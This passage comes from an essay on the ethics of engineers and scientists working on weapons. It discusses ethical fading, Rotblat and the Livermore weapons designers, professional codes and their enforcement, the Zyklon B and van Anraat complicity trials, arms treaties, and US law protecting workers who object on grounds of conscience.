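If engineers fail to act on their duties because they don't know enough ethics, ethics professors should do better. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also compare people's answers with direct evidence of what they did.

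Ethicists had somewhat stricter views on average, but Schwitzgebel (2011) found in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that they did not behave significantly better on any issue than both other philosophers and other professors. Meat is the clearest example. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60% of ethicists called regularly eating the meat of mammals morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal.

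Someone who thinks it is wrong to eat meat regularly can still eat it occasionally without contradicting herself, so one evening meal does not prove that any particular ethicist is inconsistent. It is still odd that a difference of 41 percentage points in opinion made no detectable difference to whether people ate meat at dinner. Hardship can't explain this, because skipping meat doesn't put anyone's visa at risk, as refusing work can. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that ethicists are neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the views they express. So an engineer who studies ethics may come to think that more kinds of work are wrong without becoming more likely to refuse them.

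### Moral disengagement and ethical fading

Moral disengagement, in Albert Bandura's sense, keeps people from feeling guilty by separating what they do from the standards they hold. They may present the act as moral, shift responsibility to someone else or play down the harm. Abdalla and colleagues put 18% of the students in this category, which made it the most common kind of explanation for their level of concern. One student dismissed worries about privacy by asking "what's the worst they could do to me?"

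Calling an explanation moral disengagement assumes it is a bad one. An engineer who says her missile prevents war is presenting her work as moral, whether or not she is right. An engineer who says she is less responsible than the officer who orders a strike may also be right, at least by Lepora and Goodin's way of grading blame. Researchers can't tell from an engineer's words alone whether her explanation is a good one.

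Whether people apply a reason consistently can help show whether it is an excuse. Some of the students who supported government spying on patriotic grounds were happy for the government to spy on foreigners but not on Americans. There are arguments for treating citizens differently, but a student who had not thought of any was probably just excusing harm to other people.

In other cases people don't need an excuse because they have stopped seeing a moral question. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that self-deception lets people act in their own interest while falsely believing they have kept to their principles. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* gives the example of someone who says the company didn't bribe anyone but only "greased the wheels".

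Tenbrunsel and Messick name four things that make this easier, and the crop-survey engineer could meet all of them.

- **Euphemisms.** Her manager's task list mentions "small moving objects" and never people.
- **A slippery slope.** She first improves the detection of cattle at dusk, then of vehicles, then of anything warm that moves, and no single step seems much worse than the one before.
- **Mistakes about causes.** When a strike kills a family, she thinks of the officer who ordered it and not of the software that picked out the house.
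- **Seeing things from one's own position.** She knows how tired she is and how much her team needs the contract, but she has never met anyone who lives under the drones.

An engineer for whom the ethical question has faded is not showing weakness of will, because she never judges that she ought to refuse. If a friend asked her whether she was doing anything wrong, she could sincerely answer no. That may excuse her a little if her manager chose the euphemisms for the work, but not if she prefers them because they are comfortable.

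Tenbrunsel and Messick expect ethics training to have only limited effect, because it usually ignores self-deception. A course can teach people to reason about a dilemma and still leave them unable to notice one at work. It might help more to write in the specification who will use the software and what it will do to people, in words a stranger would understand.

### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

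The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb. In a 1985 essay, quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled how he had "convinced" himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop the Germans from using one. At dinner in March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were dying by the thousands every day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked but did not leave.

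Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, later explained in an interview published by the National Security Archive that he was very unhappy but couldn't be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut to the bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its project, he asked to go home. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

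Several of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, gives the reasons they offered for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

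Only the third group was clearly acting against its own judgement. Those who wanted to end the war with Japan had a new reason for the work, and Rotblat disagreed with them about whether it was good enough. The curious scientists postponed the question, much as the student who went to the cinema postponed writing his paper, but unlike him they did not know when it would be too late. By the time they took it up, after a successful test, they had lost most of their power to influence the answer.

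Four decades later, Rotblat was recalling the motives of people he disagreed with, and he could not have known what most of a very large workforce thought. He also wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation, because people seem to abandon their moral ideas once a war begins.

Rotblat's departure could not have set much of an example for scientists with similar doubts, because they would have heard only the official reason for it. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that its main claims were false, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

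### Weapons scientists who thought their work was right

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist before he studied the people who design nuclear weapons. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he once debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. The scientist's passionate belief that his work was important and honourable impressed him. In 1987, Gusterson moved to Livermore, where he lived with people who worked at the laboratory, went to their churches and joined their basketball team. He described them in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

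In a 2008 interview with Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, Gusterson said he had expected to find conservative supporters of Ronald Reagan. But many of the scientists were Democrats, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians. Most saw little conflict between their religion and their work, because they were sure nobody would ever use the weapons. One said he could never work on conventional weapons because that would be immoral.

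That man had a moral limit and kept to it. People who think nuclear weapons are obviously worse than napalm may find his view strange, but that does not mean he was ignoring his conscience.

In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research*, Brown (1989), a Livermore weapons scientist, argued that he and his colleagues thought about the morality of their work more than most people did. He saw the aim as preventing war, and each year without a major war between the superpowers as further evidence that deterrence worked. He said that the demonstrators at the gates made him consider the ethics more thoroughly and eventually strengthened his convictions. It bothered him that critics made up theories about the scientists' motives instead of answering their arguments.

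Brown also gave examples of Livermore scientists who had disagreed with the government. While the laboratory was developing the warhead for the MX missile, its analysts concluded that every proposal for where to base the missile was flawed, and told a presidential commission so. People who only wanted to keep their funding would have had little reason to do this, though it doesn't show that the warhead was a good idea.

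Others who had worked in or studied the laboratories described much less reflection. The Los Alamos Study Group reprints a passage in which Gusterson quotes Donald King, an administrator who left to join the anti-nuclear movement. King's impression was that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and it paid well, and had never thought much about whether it was moral. Debra Rosenthal said that scientists at two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, never discussed the ethics of their own work. Brown was defending his laboratory and King had rejected his, so neither was neutral, but each may have been right about the people he knew best.

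Gusterson found some signs of ethical fading even among people with firm convictions. The scientists always said "device" instead of "bomb", and "carbonized" instead of "burned" when they talked about people. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book, reports that most of them mentioned what the weapons could do to human beings only in passing. A person can also sincerely believe in deterrence and still avoid learning things that might complicate the belief. Gusterson told Caldicott about a warhead designer who flatly denied that the United States had promised, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to negotiate an end to the arms race. Gusterson was so annoyed that he posted the designer a copy.

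The review criticises Gusterson for describing the scientists' beliefs without judging whether they are right. This criticism is fair, because understanding why someone thinks a weapon is harmless does not show that it is harmless.

According to the review, Gusterson also compared three scientists who had seen above-ground nuclear tests. The first called the blast impressive and interesting. The second felt a heaviness that led to lasting doubts about his work. The third crouched in terror, his heart pounding, and urinated in his trousers. He could discuss the weapons in the same technical language as his colleagues, but the memory of that fear eventually led him to stop working on them.

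## What professional codes require and how they are enforced

An engineer who can't decide whether weapons work is right might consult her profession's code of ethics. Professional societies write these codes partly to guide their members. As Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain, societies have historically also used codes to establish their status as professions and to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. This required a review board that could deter members from misconduct.

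### Clauses that could apply to weapons

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". IEEE, an international society for electrical engineers and people in related fields, uses the same words. Neither code mentions weapons, and what the clause means for weapons work depends on who counts as the public. If the public is the population of the engineer's own country, building a missile that protects them fits the clause. If the public is everyone, it includes both the people attacked by drones and the people an army is defending. The clause doesn't settle who counts or how to weigh one group against the other, so Forge and Karp could both accept it.

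NSPE also requires engineers to act for their employers as "faithful agents or trustees". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life, the engineer must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. This rule applies more clearly to a faulty weapon than to one that works. If the crop-survey engineer found that her software mistook tractors for tanks, and her manager shipped it anyway, she would have to report it. It is much less clear that she would have to report software that worked perfectly for an army fighting an unjust war.

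IEEE members also agree to "avoid injuring others", but this seems to be about how people treat one another at work rather than weapons work. The detailed clause covers injury by "false or malicious actions, rumors or any other verbal or physical abuses", and it comes after rules against discrimination and harassment.

The code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in 2018 comes closest to addressing weapons. If a system is meant to cause harm, those responsible must "ensure that the harm is ethically justified". They must also undo or reduce unintended harm as far as possible. ACM members may therefore build lethal systems that they can justify, but the clause leaves that judgement to the people building the system and does not require them to consult anyone else. Managers who sincerely believe in their company's missile can easily conclude that they have complied.

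ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons is about a fictional defence contractor, Q Industries. Protesters have been attacking its robots and drones, so Q adds facial recognition and then automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments then ask in secret meetings for lethal versions. When Q's leaders agree, some of the original engineers resign and plan to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

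ACM concludes that the harm is not justified, partly because innocent people would suffer pain or death without due process. It thinks the engineers are right to warn the public, even if they break their agreements by doing so. But it also considers Q's lawsuit justified and says that the engineers must accept the consequences. In this case, enforcement penalises the engineers for doing what the code recommends. The case is also easy to judge, because few people would defend a drone that shoots protesters, so it offers an engineer little guidance on a well-tested air-defence system.

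### What an offender can lose

ACM expected all of its nearly 100,000 members to follow the 2018 code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. Under the procedures in place in 2022, anyone could complain about a member, normally within 180 days. The penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. If a member contested a penalty at a full hearing, three-quarters of ACM's governing council had to approve it.

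IEEE can censure, suspend or expel a member. Under the IEEE (2022) bylaws, a hearing board's findings stand only if two-thirds of the directors present uphold them. The directors may reduce the recommended penalty but not increase it. In 2021, IEEE extended the time limit for reporting violations from two years to five and set up a single channel that accepts anonymous reports (The Institute, *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations*, 2021).

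A ban on publishing could seriously damage a computer science professor's career, but it would hardly affect a missile engineer whose employer doesn't care which professional societies she belongs to. Societies also can't expel people who never joined.

Losing a licence is a heavier penalty. American states license engineers, and their boards adopt their own rules of conduct, which overlap with NSPE's. PDH Academy's *Ethical Practice for FL PEs* (2020), a training course for Florida engineers, describes an engineer who certified that repairs would prevent settlement, although they would only reduce it under some conditions. The board imposed a $1,000 fine, $14,603.25 in costs, a reprimand and two years' probation, with a compulsory ethics course.

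Someone who signs plans for buildings needs a licence. But most states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer they work for, and software developers rarely need a licence at all. So the missile engineer and the crop-survey engineer probably have no licence to lose. Licensing boards also mostly punish incompetent or dishonest engineering, which doesn't cover designing an accurate missile.

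Secrecy makes weapons work even harder to police. A complaint needs facts, and a colleague who passes on facts about a classified project may be committing a crime. ACM's ethics chair and chief executive could also decline any complaint at their discretion, for instance because another institution had a more substantial interest in it. ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders can't tell how often it punishes anyone or for what. According to Communications of the ACM, some people think the organization should disclose more about the violations it finds.

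American professional societies may also have limited freedom to adopt stricter rules. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down NSPE's ban on competitive bidding. The court rejected NSPE's argument that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public (NSPE, 2026). A ban on weapons contracts would not concern prices, but a society that organised its members to refuse a customer might face a similar legal challenge.

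### The ethics board's rulings on military work

In 1954, NSPE set up a Board of Ethical Review to apply its code to hypothetical cases. The board's opinions show how experienced engineers interpret the code, but the board does not punish anyone.

In NSPE Case 06-8, the Army mobilises a reserve officer, a professional engineer in private practice, to work as a design engineer using his civilian skills. Military law will govern his conduct and exempt him from civil liability, but he believes that his professional obligations still apply. NSPE's board agreed, calling following one's conscience "a fundamental human right that cannot be abrogated by civil or military authority". It said that he could raise professional concerns within the chain of command.

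The board then conceded that he generally could not resign or report his concerns to anyone outside the military, so in practice military law would regulate his behaviour. He still has his professional obligation, although nobody will enforce it and he may suffer for acting on it. The ruling is less clear about what he should do if that obligation conflicts with military law. The board wanted him to respect the code as far as his orders allowed, which is hard to reconcile with a right that no military authority can take away. It did not try to settle the ethics of military service, and the case did not include a particular order that he might have to refuse.

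NSPE's Case 25-1, *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, is closer to the missile engineer's position. Engineer Z, a licensed engineer, works for a private firm that designs equipment for moving and loading live shells, bombs and guided missiles. The equipment protects crews from accidental explosions, but it also lets them load faster, which makes the weapons more lethal. Engineer Z begins to have doubts during the design reviews and tells the firm that they will finish the project but would then like to move to a team that does no munitions work.

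The board asked whether Engineer Z could ethically take part, knowing that the equipment would both protect military personnel and make munitions more lethal. It answered that it was ethical to work on protecting personnel, and also ethical to decline, on grounds of conscience, to make munitions more lethal. This avoids the hardest part of the question, because the same equipment does both. The board came closer to an answer in its discussion, where it said that some engineers choose to build weapons and others don't, and that Engineer Z should follow their own conscience. In a footnote, the board added that it was not deciding on the ethics of war.

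A ruling that everyone should follow their conscience establishes what the profession will tolerate, but not whose conscience is right. The board also never asked whether the public, whose safety engineers must hold paramount, includes the people the army fires the shells at. If it does, the code might require more than a personal choice.

The board suggested that staying on the project might be the best way for Engineer Z to save lives. It relied on Case 22-10, in which a trainee engineer refused to design a wasteful irrigation system for a resort in a dry region. The board thought the trainee would do more good by offering the client a less wasteful design. The comparison is weak because a resort can be satisfied with a system that uses less water, but an army that wants to fire faster can't get what it wants from equipment that spares the people it is firing at.

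The board's second question was whether Engineer Z could ethically agree to finish this project but refuse future munitions work. It said yes, because a faithful agent would finish the project. But if Engineer Z is right to object to the work, finishing it already contributes to something wrong, and moving to other work after delivery doesn't help the people the munitions kill.

The board hoped that the firm would agree to the transfer, but said that Engineer Z would probably have to resign if it didn't. In the earlier Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence company pressed his managers to reject a subcontractor's work as too slow and expensive, and they put him on three months' probation. The board decided that he had a right, but no duty, to keep pressing, and warned that whistleblowers may lose their jobs. It said that NSPE's code requires engineers to withdraw from a project and report it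 only if the project endangers the public.

### Hired experts or independent judges

The philosopher Deborah Johnson uses the phrase "guns for hire" for the view that engineers should offer their skills to anyone who will pay, presumably as long as the work is legal. She thinks the engineer and writer Samuel Florman comes very close to holding this view.

Anyone who thinks elected governments should decide what the military may do has some reason to accept the view. A comparison with defence lawyers also supports it. They represent clients they dislike because the legal system works better when everyone can get a lawyer. Perhaps a country is also better off when every lawful project can get an engineer.

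But in court, a judge and an opposing lawyer limit what a defence lawyer can achieve, while the people a missile may hit get no hearing before an army fires it. In its strongest form, the view implies that the missile engineer would fail in her professional role by leaving, which few people would accept.

The opposite view is that a profession owes the public its independent judgement, including about what its work is for. Papadopoulos and Hable (2008), in *Including Questions of Military and Defense Technology in Engineering Ethics Education*, cite the engineer Aarne Vesilind, who observed that a country can wage war without lawyers or accountants but not without engineers. They estimated that defence work took up about 9% of American engineers' working time, and over 20% in aerospace. Yet a sociologist they quote at second hand says that engineers have not traditionally thought it their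 duty to question the purposes their work serves.

Independent judgement need not lead to refusal. Brown thought hard about nuclear deterrence and went on designing warheads. Independent judgement also doesn't usually give engineers a veto over elected governments, because most engineers can be replaced. An engineer whose skills are so rare that the project can't continue without her probably needs better reasons for refusing than the others do.

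Engineers have less independence than doctors or lawyers who run their own practices, because most engineers are employees. Stephen Unger, an engineer who campaigned for professional ethics within IEEE, pointed out that engineers have to choose among limited job opportunities, which is partly why so many work on military projects. To exercise independent judgement, engineers may need someone to support them when it displeases their employers.

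### An experiment with ACM's code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether showing people the code changes what they say they would do. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Only 51 of the developers had heard of ACM before the study, and 39 knew it had a code.

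Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

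Among both students and professionals, the answers of those who had seen the code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

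With only about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on one person in ten. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared ACM's code with a general reminder rather than with nothing. Participants also reported what they would do in an imaginary job where nobody could punish or support them. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies in other fields, of which six found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two found no significant effect. The 2018 result is good evidence that one look at a code does not change developers' decisions much, but weak evidence about a code that people study, discuss and see their managers apply.

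Knowing about a real case was associated with a larger difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. This part was not an experiment, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway. Still, an engineer might learn more from a detailed account of a strike that went wrong than from a clause about public welfare.

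### Oaths and guidelines for scientists

Some proposals rely on conscience alone. When Rotblat received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, he suggested a voluntary oath for scientists, like the Hippocratic oath for doctors. American engineers already have the Engineers' Creed, a short statement that engineering societies and schools use at ceremonies. NSPE's *More Ethics Resources* compares it to the Hippocratic oath.

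An oath adds a promise to whatever duty the person already had. A physicist who swears in front of witnesses never to work on weapons of mass destruction has a second reason to refuse, and this public resolution may make it harder for her to give way later. But an oath does little for someone who has never thought about the question, and people who want weapons jobs can decline to swear. An oath that every scientist could accept would also have to be vague. The Livermore scientists could have sincerely sworn to use science only for the good of humanity and carried on designing warheads.

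Chemists from many countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015 with the support of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning those weapons. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit people and the environment, protect chemicals and equipment from theft and misuse, and teach others about the risks. Chemists don't swear an oath to follow the guidelines, but universities, companies and societies can use them when they write their own codes.

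The Tianjin guidelines of 2021 do the same for biologists. Scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, the successor to the network that issued the 2005 biosecurity principles. The guidelines' ten principles cover research from planning to publication and give responsibilities to institutions as well. If a laboratory builds them into its routine, they may reach a biologist who has never considered misuse, whereas an oath would not. Neither set of guidelines carries its own penalties.

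Chemists and biologists had an easier time writing ethical guidelines than engineers would. Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, and criminal law punishes people who make them, so the guidelines did not have to settle whether such weapons are wrong. There is no such agreement about missiles or targeting software, so engineers would probably have to choose between vague guidelines and ones that many of their colleagues would reject.

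### What a code can do without penalties

ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* opens by warning that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty". The public-welfare clause is nearly empty on weapons, because the missile engineer can read it and still not know whether to stay in the job. The cause is the clause's vagueness, not the lack of penalties. A clear rule can guide people who want to do right even if nobody enforces it, whereas harsh penalties for breaking a vague rule would only make them anxious.

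Even a vague code can help someone who refuses a task explain her refusal better. A manager can dismiss "I don't feel right about this" as a matter of temperament, but it is harder to dismiss an engineer who points out that the ACM code requires the team to show that the harm is justified, and asks who has done so. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work that lists having a reason to decline unethical tasks as one benefit of a code. But a manager can also cite codes, including the NSPE clause that requires engineers to act as faithful agents for their employers or clients.

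Engineers can apply a professional code to weapons work only if they have practised doing so. Papadopoulos and Hable found that only seven of 17 engineering ethics textbooks covered military work in any depth. Of the 261 cases in an online library for teaching engineering, six dealt directly with the ethics of such work.

A professional society can also support engineers who follow its code. In the 1970s, BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, fired three engineers who had raised safety concerns about its automated trains. The engineers sued, and in 1975 IEEE filed a brief arguing that engineers have an implied contract to practise ethically, so an employer may not dismiss them for doing so. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*, the parties settled out of court. Three years later, IEEE set up a committee that could discipline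 members and support those whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the code.

IEEE later drew back from this role. In 1996 it opened an ethics hotline that advised engineers, but its executive committee soon closed it. Unger, who chaired the ethics committee at the time, complains in IEEE's *Ethics and Ethical Support* that the executive committee acted on unsubstantiated grounds and without hearing his committee's case. A critic's submission, ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics and Gaps*, quotes a rule IEEE's directors approved in 2005 to keep the ethics and conduct committee out of disputes between employees and employers.

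IEEE's 2022 bylaws still allow it to support engineers who risk their livelihoods by following its code of ethics. The ethics and conduct committee first investigates the request for support and reports to the directors, who decide whether to help. By then, an engineer who refused to work on a targeting system may have been out of a job for months.

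## Laws that punish weapons suppliers and laws that protect people who refuse

Professional societies have little power over weapons work, but states can imprison people who supply weapons to criminals and stop employers from dismissing people who refuse military work. The threat of prison might deter a supplier who doesn't care about the victims, and job protection might help an engineer who cares but can't afford to be out of work. Both kinds of law exist, but they leave many cases uncovered.

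### The Zyklon B trial

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that arranged the supply of Zyklon B, a pesticide that gave off almost pure prussic acid. The German army and civilian customers used it to kill lice and other vermin. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, also used it to murder prisoners, mostly at Auschwitz.

Bruno Tesch owned the firm, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, ran it while Tesch was travelling, for up to 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, the senior technician, was a zoologist who supervised fumigations and inspected delousing chambers. The prosecution accused all three of supplying Zyklon B "well knowing" what the SS would do with it. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), the judge advocate, who advised the court, said it had to be sure of three facts: that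 Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied that gas, and that the accused had known it was for killing people.

All three denied knowing. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read a travel report in which Tesch recommended killing Jews in the same way as vermin and offered to train the SS. The bookkeeper made a note of it, then burned the note on a friend's advice. A stenographer said that Tesch had told her about the gassing that summer and had seemed as shocked as she was.

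The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher. It argued that a competent businessman must have noticed how much gas was going to Auschwitz, nearly two tons a month by early 1944, and the judge advocate reminded the court that Weinbacher earned a commission on profits. His lawyer replied that killing people takes far less gas than killing insects, so the orders would not have looked suspicious. That was a serious point, and an inference from business habits seems weak grounds for a death sentence. But the court convicted both Weinbacher and Tesch, and the British hanged them.

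The court acquitted Drosihn without giving reasons. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew about the gas's use, if he could neither influence nor prevent its transfer to Auschwitz. That is probably why he was acquitted, though the court may simply have believed that he didn't know. Kutz would hold a technician who did know accountable, even if he could not have stopped the deliveries. Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that nobody was prosecuting the bookkeeper, who said he had known since 1942.

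Tesch's lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had not cooperated. The court did not reduce the sentence.

### Frans van Anraat's chemicals

Tesch's firm supplied a finished poison, whereas the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold an ingredient, thiodiglycol. It is used to make inks and dyes, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Iraq used mustard gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish population. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), van Anraat bought over 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical.

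According to *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a press report published by NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, the Dutch courts found that van Anraat knew from 1986 at the latest that Iraq was turning his chemical into poison gas and would use it in the war. The appeal judges thought he had acted only for money, without any sympathy for the regime's aims, so the factor Lepora and Goodin call shared purpose was absent. He was guilty of complicity in war crimes because he had knowingly made a large contribution.

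Prosecutors also charged van Anraat with complicity in genocide, but the courts acquitted him. Although he knew about the gas, the evidence did not show even that he had knowingly accepted a reasonable chance that Iraq's leaders intended genocide, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

When the trial court sentenced van Anraat in 2005, the presiding judge said he could not argue that the attacks "would have happened even without his contribution", Dawn reported. The appeal judges agreed that an accessory's help need not be indispensable, as long as it made the crime easier. They still gave great weight to Iraq's dependence on him, as Lepora and Goodin would, and raised his sentence from 15 years to 17. In 2009, the Supreme Court cut six months from the sentence because the last appeal had taken too long.

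### What a prosecutor has to prove

To convict a supplier as an accessory on the reasoning in these two cases, a prosecutor has to prove roughly four things:

1. **A crime by someone else.** Supplying a weapon that nobody misuses is not complicity.
2. **A contribution.** The goods must have helped, but the criminal need not have depended on them.
3. **Knowledge.** Tesch and van Anraat knew about a specific use of what they sold, and not merely that someone might misuse it. A court can infer this from how a person ran the business, and Dutch law also allows for someone who knowingly accepts a reasonable chance of the crime.
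4. **Influence over the supply.** Tesch, Weinbacher and van Anraat could all have stopped deliveries. This condition comes from the judge advocate's advice about Drosihn, and the Dutch judges had no need to discuss it because van Anraat ran his own business.

The treaty that created the International Criminal Court may set a higher bar for conviction. An accessory must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and lawyers disagree about whether someone who only wants the money meets that requirement.

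Suppliers of weapons other than poison gas can also be punished. In the *Kouwenhoven* case (2017), the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted a Dutch timber trader who had supplied arms to Charles Taylor's government in Liberia, and sentenced him to 19 years in prison. The appeal judges in van Anraat's case had already warned that people who trade in weapons or their raw materials risk long prison sentences unless they are more vigilant.

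Engineers face less legal risk than traders. If the crop-survey engineer kept improving her software after learning that an army was using it to deliberately attack civilians, she would be acting knowingly, as Tesch did. She could not say, as Drosihn did, that she had nothing to do with what the firm supplied. But her directors decide who gets the software, and a prosecutor would probably start with them. Engineers have still been punished for such work. In 1948, a Soviet tribunal sentenced Kurt Prüfer and Karl Schultze, who had designed cremation ovens and ventilation for Auschwitz, to 25 years in labour camps, but Soviet justice at the time is a poor guide to what a prosecutor would have to prove elsewhere.

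The law leaves a larger gap when the war itself is unjust. Soldiers who kill other soldiers by lawful means commit no war crime, even if their country should never have attacked. Aggression is a crime under international law, but only leaders who can direct a state's actions can commit it. So an engineer whose missiles kill only soldiers defending their country against an invasion is not an accessory to any crime, although Fichtelberg would say that she is wrong to work for that employer.

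### Weapons that are crimes to make

The law of complicity applies only after someone has committed or attempted a crime. Treaties on chemical and biological weapons let states punish people much earlier. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Article VII requires each state to make these acts crimes for anyone in its territory and for its citizens abroad. The convention counts ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes. If such laws had been in force in the 1980s, van Anraat could have gone to prison for selling thiodiglycol for mustard gas even if Iraq had never used the gas.

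The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is less explicit. Article IV requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the development and production of these weapons on their territory, but does not mention criminal law. Many states passed criminal laws anyway. In Britain, developing chemical or biological weapons is punishable by up to life imprisonment. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to have effective laws against private groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

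Resolution 1540 covers only people who are not acting under a state's lawful authority, so it does not affect an engineer in a national weapons laboratory. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 requires criminal penalties, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions also require penalties, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the mine treaty.

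No treaty of this kind covers most other weapons. A missile engineer at a licensed company commits no crime by designing a missile, and neither does a Livermore physicist who designs a warhead. If Forge is right, their work is wrong, but the law puts no pressure on them to stop.

### The foundry worker and the tank turrets

Someone who stops doing weapons work may need protection. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that rolled sheet steel for industry. After about a year the foundry closed, and his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He looked for a transfer, but all the remaining departments made weapons. He asked to be laid off, and when the company refused, he quit. Indiana then denied him unemployment benefits because he had left for personal reasons.

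Indiana's highest court thought Thomas was inconsistent because he refused to make tank turrets but said he would willingly make raw steel that another company might turn into tanks. A friend at the plant, also a Jehovah's Witness, saw nothing wrong with working on the turrets. The court concluded that Thomas had made a "personal philosophical choice".

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision eight to one in *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Thomas had drawn a line and "it is not for us to say" that it was an unreasonable one. The Court also declined to decide which of the two Witnesses understood their faith better. It asked only whether Thomas had quit because he honestly believed his religion forbade the work.

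The line Thomas drew between making steel and making turrets is easy to defend, because making turrets is closer to the killing and has no other purpose. But the Court avoided any such argument, and it would have given the same protection to a man who refused to make steel as well. The decision is therefore no evidence that Thomas had a duty to refuse. It also gave him unemployment benefits but not his job back, and only because his objection was religious, the only kind protected by the constitutional clause he relied on.

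### Objections without religion in America and Britain

An American engineer with a secular objection to weapons work is protected mainly by the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate on grounds of religion. The federal agency that enforces it counts a moral or ethical belief as religious if the person holds it as strongly as a traditional religious view. A lifelong pacifist with no religion might qualify. Her employer would then have to accommodate her, for instance by giving her other work, unless that placed a substantial burden on the business. *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a Supreme Court decision, made this standard harder for employers to meet.

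An engineer who objects to one war or one customer will probably fail this test, because the agency does not treat political opinions as religion. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Some state courts forbid dismissals that violate clear public policy, but an objection of conscience alone is rarely enough to win such a case. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation* (1980), a doctor refused to work on a drug containing saccharin because she feared it was unsafe. New Jersey's highest court ruled against her and said that employees have no right to keep a job while refusing research merely because it conflicts with their personal morals.

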